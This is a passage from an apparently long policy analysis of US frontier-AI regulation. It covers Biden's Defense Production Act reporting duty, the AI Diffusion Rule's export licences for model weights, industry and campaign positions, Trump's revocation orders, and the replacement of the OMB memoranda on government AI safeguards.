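This would have filled a gap in the export rules, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but generally not the rental of computing time on chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) pointed out that once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would restrict cloud computing services, even those used to develop AI in China.

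### Objections to the reporting duty

Republicans in Congress argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. Critics said that he was using it to supervise a civilian industry without asking Congress. In March 2024 a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI".

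The reply to this objection is that the Act gives the president wide discretion to collect information and specifically mentions studies of industry. That wording seems broad enough to cover a survey of AI companies. It less clearly covers permanent quarterly reports on safety, because the same reasoning would let a president demand safety tests from almost any industry that sells to the military. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

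Critics also complained about the burden on companies. BIS estimated that answering its questions would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which is very little for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

But BIS could have asked questions beyond the topics in the rule, so its estimate may have been too low. The companies would also have had to trust the government with some of their most valuable secrets. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A break-in at BIS could have given a foreign government the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer. That risk seems to me more serious than the paperwork.

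*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to computing thresholds. Such thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It performed close to that year's leading American models, but by the rule of thumb above, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models.

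Defenders of compute thresholds can accept this. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold only decided who had to answer questions, so including a harmless model would have meant some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model would have been worse, and regular updates to the threshold could have prevented only some of those misses. The case for using compute to trigger a licence requirement is weaker, because a mistake can stop a company from doing business.

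### The licence to export model weights

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before Biden left office. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises Commerce to require licences for exports of sensitive goods and technology. BIS cited warnings from intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance.

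Most of the rule dealt with chips. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries still could not buy them, and more than 120 countries in between faced national caps. The standard cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country over three years. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that data-centre operators could apply for a trusted status, under which their chips would not count towards the national cap, if they met requirements such as those on cybersecurity and ownership.

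Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule's control on AI model weights as the first of its kind. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting those weights to any country required a licence, but companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could use an exception for many transfers. The control also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad using American technology.

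The licence would not have applied to any open-weight model. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one.

Under the open-weight exemption, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it could publish them to the whole world without one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes this gap and explains that it is hard to close because American courts have treated computer code as speech, so restrictions on publishing it could violate the First Amendment.

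### Why an export licence is not a licence to release

The AI Diffusion Rule would have based licence decisions largely on who was going to receive a model's weights and where. It would not have required an American company to get permission to train a model in the United States, use it internally or sell it to Americans, even if the model had failed safety tests.

Selling to foreigners was not necessarily an export either. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. But BIS historically took the view that a company exported nothing when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Most customers use closed frontier models this way,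 sending questions to the developer's servers and getting answers back while the weights stay on those servers.

The rule came closest to controlling training within the United States when foreign customers rented American computers. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, companies would then have had to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could go to a country for which a licence was required. Even then, the licence concerned where the weights went after training.

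Export law can support broader restrictions than those in this rule. In June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

### Opposition to the export rule and its withdrawal

TechRound reported that chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against the rule for months, warning that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Many friendly governments disliked being in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. These complaints were mostly about chips. The control on weights affected only a handful of developers, most of them American companies that could use the exception.

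The rule's supporters worried that chips sold to middle-tier countries would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would rent them in those countries. Caps would have limited both, and would have kept the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Their success would have depended on how soon Chinese companies could make enough good chips to supply the countries whose purchases the United States was capping.

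Ten days after Trump took office, the law firm Gibson Dunn said in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that it expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating his officials. On 13 May 2025, however, BIS told companies in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that they would not have to comply. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The compliance date was 15 May, so no developer ever had to get a licence for model weights under the rule.

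The announcement left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS declined to enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO to examine the announcement. In May 2026 GAO concluded that a blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which would then have had a chance to overturn it.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Biden rule, because the government has five years to bring a case for a violation. A later administration could in theory have penalised companies for exports that Trump's officials had told them they were free to make.

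BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same regulation now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying American company. They also need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

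The second requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the size at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster. Gibson Dunn's prediction was therefore partly right. Trump's Commerce Department kept Biden's concern about Chinese access to American computing power, and in November 2026 it extended controls to chip rentals, which the earlier export rules had largely not covered.

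### Whether reporting was a first step towards licensing

Opponents of Biden's order saw its safety provisions as the start of heavier regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described a draft as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The reporting rule gives this suspicion some support. BIS would have collected the information an agency would need to license frontier models: who was developing them, where the large clusters were, which training runs were planned and how the models did in tests. Granting and refusing export licences is already a large part of BIS's work.

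The same threshold also served three purposes within four months. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring reports at 10²⁶ operations. Romney's group then used that number in a bill that would have let a new Commerce office block releases, and in January 2025 BIS used it for export licences.

There is a good case, however, that reporting was useful in itself. The Defense Production Act let BIS collect information from companies, but a permit system based on that information would have required a new law. BIS said the government might use the information to encourage model development, invest in the defence industry and ensure that safeguards were adequate. Someone who opposes licensing can still want the government to know what companies are building, if only so that officials do not have to guess after an accident. Commerce's report on open-weight models had similarly recommended gathering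 evidence before restricting anything.

Both sides may have been right, because the reports could have supplied evidence for or against licensing. If several years of tests had found nothing alarming, Congress would have had less reason to act. The answers to the 2024 survey might show which side the evidence supported, but they are confidential.

The export rule is better evidence of what Biden's officials were willing to do. They created a narrow licence for frontier model weights, with large exemptions, and did it without Congress because the 2018 export law already gave them the power. They issued the rule in their last week in office and gave companies four months to prepare, which left Trump's officials to decide whether it would take effect.

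## Why policy changed: the 2024 campaign, appointments and industry positions

At a campaign rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Defense One, 2024). Biden had signed the order no more than about two months earlier, and Trump was still more than a year from taking office. Several events often used to explain the repeal happened after this promise. Prominent technology investors endorsed Trump in July 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington in January 2025, and Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that government pre-approval of AI would be "disastrous". These events came too late to explain why Trump decided to repeal the order, but they may explain how far his officials went and what they put in its place.

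### The repeal pledge

The Republican Party made the promise part of its platform in July 2024. A committee approved the platform on 8 July, and the national convention adopted it a week later. In the platform's two sentences on AI, the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

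The Republican platform does not specify which ideas it means, but my guess is the order's passages on civil rights and fairness. By then, according to Defense One, the order had led to guidance on the use of AI in government benefits and a rule applying anti-discrimination law to AI in health programmes. The platform does not mention reporting duties, dangerous capabilities or licences, so it is poor evidence that Republicans had considered frontier AI policy and rejected it. The reporting duty was part of an order that they also disliked for other reasons.

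Both complaints reappeared in the order that Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order criticised "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Fortune, 2025). It also mentioned "human flourishing".

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, blamed Biden for the pledge. In comments reprinted in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Thierer argued that Biden had claimed so much authority over AI without Congress that he "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". This plausibly explains why AI became a campaign issue, but it overstates the damage in Congress, because Romney's bipartisan group produced both its licensing framework and its bill after Biden signed the order.

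### The investors' case that licensing protects large firms

The best-developed argument against licensing came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen was making it before Biden issued his order. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Andreessen published an essay urging governments not to let big AI companies use false claims about risk to shield themselves from competition (summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*). A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers", according to Fortune (2023).

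The argument starts with the cost of a licence, much of which is fixed. A company needs lawyers, test results and enough money to survive while it waits for an answer, whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Large companies can afford this and have the staff to influence how the regulator writes its tests. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) described successful companies as pulling "the rope ladder up behind them". The manifesto covers much more than AI, including cryptocurrency, blocked mergers and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

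Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen discussed the manifesto and endorsed Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, they read the platform's AI pledge aloud, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan. Horowitz also complained that people in Biden's White House believed only a few companies would ever be able to build big models.

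It is hard to tell how much AI policy affected Andreessen and Horowitz's choice to endorse Trump. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported that Andreessen expected the proposed tax to end venture capital altogether, which seems the bigger worry. They also feared that Biden's order would regulate who could operate very fast supercomputers, but it only required the owners to report them.

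Guha and colleagues had raised the same worry, so it did not come only from investors. But the licensing proposals that came closest to legislation applied only above 10²⁶ operations, and few companies that small investors would call startups were close to that threshold.

The argument is stronger for startups that build products on other companies' open-weight models. If a regulator refused to let a large developer publish a model's weights, those startups could not build on it, even if they never needed a licence themselves. Congress might also lower the threshold later.

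The investors were also defending their own money, since their firm had backed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. A critic of the manifesto wrote in Tech Policy Press that the investors were really resisting consumer protection, such as the Federal Trade Commission's action against companies making false claims about AI.

After the election, Andreessen made the more serious claim that Biden's officials had told him outright not to fund AI startups. TechCrunch (2024) noted that nobody else from the meetings had confirmed this and that Andreessen had not said whom he met. It also reported that Altman, who had attended meetings with the same administration, disputed Andreessen's account of a plan to leave AI to a few companies. Without a record of the meetings, Andreessen's claim is weak evidence of what Biden's officials intended, though it shows what he believed about them or wanted others to believe.

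### Sacks, Kratsios and Krishnan

Trump chose his main AI advisers in December 2024, after the pledge and the election. David Sacks, a venture investor who had endorsed Trump that summer, became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Third Way, a centrist think tank, described him as a cryptocurrency advocate. Trump chose Michael Kratsios to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios had been chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term and then an executive at the AI data company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became senior policy adviser on AI.

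Krishnan's appointment gave the White House an adviser who knew the investors' argument from having worked among them. Sacks made a version of it in public, accusing a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to capture regulators, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". Vice President Vance suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

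Trump had promised the repeal long before he appointed these men, so they did not cause it. They had more influence on the policy that followed, since Trump's January order put Sacks and the president's science adviser among the officials responsible for writing an AI action plan. Officials with different views might have proposed a narrower reporting rule after repealing the Biden order. Not all of Trump's supporters in the industry opposed safety rules. Musk, one of his closest allies at the time, had publicly supported a California bill on frontier AI safety in August 2024. Sacks stayed involved after leaving his post, and in May 2026 he lobbied Trump against an order on government testing, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

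### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 was a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone could download it. A week later, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected. Trump described the model as a wake-up call for American industry. He had signed both of his January orders on AI by then, so the sell-off cannot have caused either.

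R1 strengthened the case for speed. Until then, people who favoured safety rules could argue that American companies had a lead comfortable enough to allow some delay. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in March that R1 was no better than several American models, but showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI concluded from this that the government should protect American developers from burdensome state laws, which Chinese developers could more easily ignore.

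Anthropic (2025) cited the same model, R1, to argue for more government testing. Its researchers had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to threaten national security, but it wanted the government to be able to check the next model like it quickly, whether American or foreign.

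People also disagreed about what R1 meant for export controls. TechTarget reported that some submissions cited R1 as a sign that Chinese companies could innovate despite chip restrictions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model on Nvidia H800 chips. He told a House committee that DeepSeek had probably obtained them before the October 2023 controls took effect (Clark, 2025). If so, R1 provides little evidence about whether those controls work.

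The model therefore did not settle any of these arguments, but it made any talk of slowing down much harder to defend.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

The companies' positions had changed a great deal by then. At a hearing of Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman whether tools like OpenAI's should be licensed. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant, and wanted an agency that could take a licence away.

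When another Republican, John Kennedy, asked for specific reforms, Altman gave these:

1. A new agency licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence.
2. The government sets safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication that a model must pass before release.
3. Independent experts audit whether the model meets the standards.

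This was stricter than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework that followed, which did not require a model to achieve any particular result. Altman wanted licensing only for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and did not think the models of 2023 needed it. He suggested that a computing threshold would be easiest, but preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

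His written testimony was also more cautious than his answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold, and registration could have meant little more than filing a form.

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed that the country had to be very careful to avoid pre-approval requirements.

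Cruz's question was loaded, and someone who favoured a light licence for a few models could have rejected the process Cruz described. But Altman did not distinguish between the two or mention his earlier proposal. He explained his answer mainly in terms of access to data, computing power and chips, and said he was nervous about setting standards too early. When the witnesses were asked whether NIST needed to set standards at all, the other three said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

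Altman still supported some regulation, but he had dropped the idea that a developer should need the government's permission. When the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves for now, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

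The change of administration gave Altman an obvious reason to say this, but it is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI had already opposed California's frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, before the election. The bill did not require licences, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. By September 2026 Altman was blaming Congress. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI.

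### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in March 2025

The White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI action plan in February 2025. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI a week later. Their submissions are better evidence of what the companies wanted than a chief executive's answers under questioning, although both companies wrote them to appeal to the new administration.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
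| --- | --- | --- |
| Government testing | "Purely voluntary", with rewards for companies that take part | Build government capacity now, and require developers to test if evidence shows critical risks |
| AI Safety Institute | Perhaps "reimagine" it as a single point of contact for companies | Preserve it and build on its testing agreements |
| The AI Diffusion Rule on chips | Keep the three tiers, admit more countries to the top one and drop its caps | Tighten it, with fewer chips exempt from review |
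| Export controls on model weights | If any, balance protection against wider use of American models | Restrict certain weights |

Neither company asked for a licence to release models in the United States. Anthropic came closest to regulation with its conditional testing requirement. It supported the proposal with evidence that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, which government testers in the US and Britain had helped to confirm. Anthropic expected much more powerful systems as early as late 2026, but it did not ask for officials to approve the test results.

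OpenAI proposed that companies give the government access to their models and information about risks in exchange for easier routes to government contracts, protection from liability and relief from state laws. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and singled out rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. Relief from state laws was the most valuable part of the proposal, but the White House could not grant it alone. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

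The arrangement would arguably not have been purely voluntary. A company that declined would still have faced the state rules from which participating competitors were exempt, and if those rules were as burdensome as OpenAI claimed, every company would have been under considerable pressure to join. The government would still have had no power to block a release, but the proposal shows how officials can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse by exempting participants from other rules.

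### The case for the change and the case against it

The administration's supporters had a stronger argument for deregulation than the slogans about doomers. Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that the United States had regulated the early internet lightly and American companies had come to dominate it. Smith added that the winner in AI would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted first, because customers who have built on one country's systems are hard to win back. On this view, a year's delay could do lasting damage, while officials could still regulate a specific harm once they understood it. Officials who write rules early also have to rely on the leading companies to explain what the rules should be.

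Cruz supported this by comparing the US with Europe, whose economy he said had matched America's in 1993 and was now far smaller. The comparison is weak evidence because he credited much of the gap to American shale gas and oil as well as technology, and because the European Union's AI Act only began to apply in February 2025, after the gap had opened. But the argument about delay does not depend on the comparison.

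Critics reply that the case for waiting to regulate until a harm is understood doesn't justify repealing the Biden order's reporting duty. They argue that the duty held up no releases, cost companies little, and could have let officials learn about dangerous abilities before the public did. Waiting makes sense only if someone in government can notice the harm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* similarly argues that the administration's later order against state laws disables safeguards without offering a workable replacement, though it acknowledges that fifty sets of state rules would be a real problem for companies.

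I find the critics more convincing on reporting and the administration's supporters more convincing on licensing, which is designed to cause delay and for which nobody had a reliable test. The investors' hope that Trump would keep the government out of AI proved optimistic. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (May 2026) argued that investors were about to get a worse version of what they had opposed under Biden.

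### What Kamala Harris might have done

If Trump's election caused the change, a victory for Vice President Kamala Harris should have led to a different policy. Harris had a longer record on AI than most candidates. She took part in the May 2023 White House meeting with AI company leaders that Altman mentioned in his written testimony. In London that November, she announced the AI Safety Institute and argued that Congress should pass laws to make AI safer without stifling innovation. She also wanted people to take present harms, such as biased algorithms and faked images, as seriously as the threat of catastrophe.

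As a candidate in 2024, Harris talked about AI mostly in terms of competition. She told the Democratic convention that America, not China, should win the contest over technologies such as AI, and in September she promised donors that she would encourage AI while protecting consumers. She did not propose a licence in any of these statements. The Washington Examiner expected her to face the same criticism as Biden over his executive order on AI, but that is better evidence of her opponents' views than of her plans.

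Harris's advisers are even weaker evidence of how she would have handled frontier models. Tony West, her brother-in-law and an influential figure in the campaign, was on leave from his job as Uber's chief legal officer, and some took this as a sign that she would be friendlier to technology companies than Biden.

All of this is weak evidence because candidates avoid detail on subjects few voters care about, a vice president's speeches state the president's policy, and Harris would have had to respond to DeepSeek and the models of 2026. The safest inference is that she would have kept the Biden order, since she had helped present it, and that BIS would have had time to finish its reporting rule. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said after leaving office that the administration had been building a foundation for its successors. His statement is consistent with that inference but leaves open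 what they would have added.

A licensing requirement would still have needed legislation from Congress. Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, and would almost certainly have made some of their gains, such as West Virginia, whoever won the presidency. Democrats were not pressing for licensing either. At the May 2025 hearing, Schatz said he did not think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval.

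## How Executive Order 14110 was revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which immediately ended any duty that depended on the order alone. On 23 January he told officials to find everything the government had done under it and remove whatever conflicted with his own policy. This second step covered much more but took longer, because officials had to handle each policy separately under the law that governed it.

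### The two January orders

Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked 68 of Biden's executive orders, many of them on diversity programmes, climate, immigration or the pandemic. The AI order took up one line in the list, and Trump gave no reasons specific to AI. He also told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review what agencies had done under all the revoked orders.

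Three days later he gave the AI part of that review to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out this procedure:

1. The advisers review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order.
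2. They identify any that conflict, or may conflict, with the new policy. That policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.
3. The agency responsible suspends, revises or rescinds the action, or proposes to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. If this takes time, the agency grants every exemption that the existing rules permit in the meantime.

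The test in step 2 was loose enough that the advisers could have justified either keeping or scrapping the same programme. For example, testing whether a model can help build weapons might burden American developers, but it might also protect national security. Trump did not tell the advisers to publish what they identified, so outsiders can judge the review only by what each agency did afterwards.

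Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda, and it finished ten days late, on 3 April. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published one day late.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), states that his 23 January order revoked Biden's. This is wrong, because the 23 January order describes Biden's order as already revoked.

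### What ended and what lasted

The effect of the revocation on each part of Biden's programme depended on its legal basis and on whether officials had finished the work.

| Part of the programme | Legal basis | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from developers and cluster owners | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | The duty ended on 20 January |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers who train large models | Biden's order, using emergency economic powers | The proposal lost its basis in Biden's order |
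| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's own order of January 2021 | The basis for a rule remained |
| The 2024 survey and the study of open-weight models | Biden's order | Officials had already finished them |
| Memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | Two acts of Congress as well as Biden's order | They stayed in force until the budget office replaced them in April |
| Licences to export model weights | The 2018 export control law | Commerce abandoned them separately in May |

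The reporting duty was the main loss for frontier AI policy. But the Commerce Department kept its older power to run industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act. Its Bureau of Industry and Security could probably have used that power to send AI companies another survey, though the president no longer required it to. A later president could restore the duty with a new order, without going to Congress.

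BIS still had the companies' answers to its 2024 survey, but the training plans they described soon went out of date. Commerce's advice on open-weight models already suited the new administration.

The companies' voluntary commitments, Biden's 2024 security memorandum and the AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order, so its revocation left all three in place.

Trump did not revoke every Biden order on AI straight away. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building AI infrastructure lasted until 23 July, according to CounselStack. Trump probably left it in place at first because he also wanted more data centres. It was not simply too recent for his list of revoked orders, which included one signed on 16 January.

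### Why the budget office replaced its memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies work. Its director under Biden, Shalanda Young, issued two memoranda on AI. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI (Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*), and M-24-18 covered how they buy it (Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*).

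Both remained in effect after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, though parts of them now referred to revoked orders. Young had taken her definition of a dual-use foundation model from the AI order and her definition of algorithmic discrimination from an order on racial equity, which Trump revoked the same day.

Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, had to replace the memoranda if he withdrew them. In a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Vought acknowledges that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. A second law, the Advancing American AI Act, required OMB to ensure that AI contracts followed that guidance. Congress had passed no comparable law requiring frontier developers to report their training runs.

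These laws left OMB considerable freedom over the guidance's content, so Vought could have turned many of Young's compulsory safeguards into advice. He kept about half of them compulsory, which is the best evidence that Trump's officials did not object to every rule about AI risk.

### Safeguards on the government's own AI

Young's and Vought's memoranda both reserved their strictest rules for AI that serves as a principal basis for important decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for benefits, gets asylum or becomes a criminal suspect. Young's memorandum divided these uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, while Vought's combined them as "high-impact" AI. Neither memorandum covered national security systems, and both exempted intelligence agencies from the required safeguards.

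Young listed nine safeguards for all such uses and six more for those affecting people's rights. Vought listed seven, some of which combined several of hers. The table compares Young's memorandum with AGORA's copy of Vought's, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

| Safeguard | Young, 2024 | Vought, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required; no use unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | Required, with a cost analysis but no such condition |
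| Independent review | Reviewer checks that the system works and the benefits outweigh the risks | Reviewer records concerns for the official who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Measuring whether the AI works worse for some demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not specifically required |
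| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right of appeal that Vought kept. If an agency uses AI to flag a benefit claim as fraudulent, the claimant can ask for a human review, but the memorandum does not require the agency to disclose that it used AI. Other laws may require the agency to explain the refusal, but a claimant who doesn't know about the AI can hardly challenge its accuracy.

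Vought's rules on discrimination are also narrower than Young's. Agencies still have to watch for violations of civil rights law and plan how to reduce any unlawful discrimination they expect. Young had also told them to compare the AI's performance across demographic groups and to correct harmful bias even where it was legal. Without that comparison, an agency might not notice that a system's results were unlawfully discriminatory.

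Vought was stricter than Young about personal responsibility. His memorandum requires a named official to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk, so investigators will know who approved the system if it later harms someone. Young required an independent evaluation but no such signature.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that Vought also dropped election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent from the list of uses automatically treated as risky. These uses could still meet his general definition of high-impact AI, but an agency now has to decide that itself.

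Young's deadline had passed four months before Vought replaced her memorandum. Agencies that had missed the deadline were no longer in breach and had another year to document their safeguards, after which they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still told agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

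### Who may set the safeguards aside

Young and Vought both gave the power to waive a safeguard to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate it. The officer must find that following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. Young's memorandum already required publication, though Brookings presents the requirement as new.

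However, Vought made it easier to avoid the safeguards without a waiver. Both directors listed types of AI that agencies should presume to be risky but let an agency decide that a particular system was an exception. Under Young, only the Chief AI Officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under Vought, according to AGORA's copy, "an appropriate agency official" can decide it and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision only if it asks.

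This change could matter more than the waiver rules. A waiver removes one or more safeguards for a stated reason, but a finding that a system is not high-impact removes all of them. Vought did not bar the official in charge of a project from making that finding about it. But the Chief AI Officer can overrule the finding, and the agency has to publish a summary.

Vought also exempted pilot programmes, including those that affect real people, if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration". Young had exempted AI that agencies were only evaluating before a purchase or testing under controlled conditions. Vought did not define the limits on scale and duration, so one agency might run a pilot on fifty people for a month and another on fifty thousand for a year.

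The administration argued that the old process was too slow. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for agencies falling behind in adopting AI. This is a reasonable defence of letting more officials make routine decisions, but it doesn't explain why Vought stopped requiring agencies to tell people about decisions against them, since agencies send those notices after the AI is in use.

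### What companies had to promise when selling AI to the government

The purchasing memoranda mattered more to frontier developers because the government could make safety a condition of a contract. Young told agencies to require vendors of risky AI, as far as practicable, to report serious incidents within 72 hours or in a timely manner, depending on severity. Vendors also had to provide the results of tests for discrimination where appropriate.

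Young set further terms for general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency, such as a chatbot for all its staff. The vendor had to document how it trained and evaluated the model, provide red-teaming results, and mark realistic AI-generated images, audio and video so that people could identify them. She also encouraged agencies to ask for red-teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, and to consider a model's energy use.

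Young also let agencies accept documents from the AI Safety Institute as part of a vendor's evidence, so a developer that had volunteered for government testing could have reused the results to win a contract. This gave companies a commercial reason to cooperate with the institute, though no law required them to.

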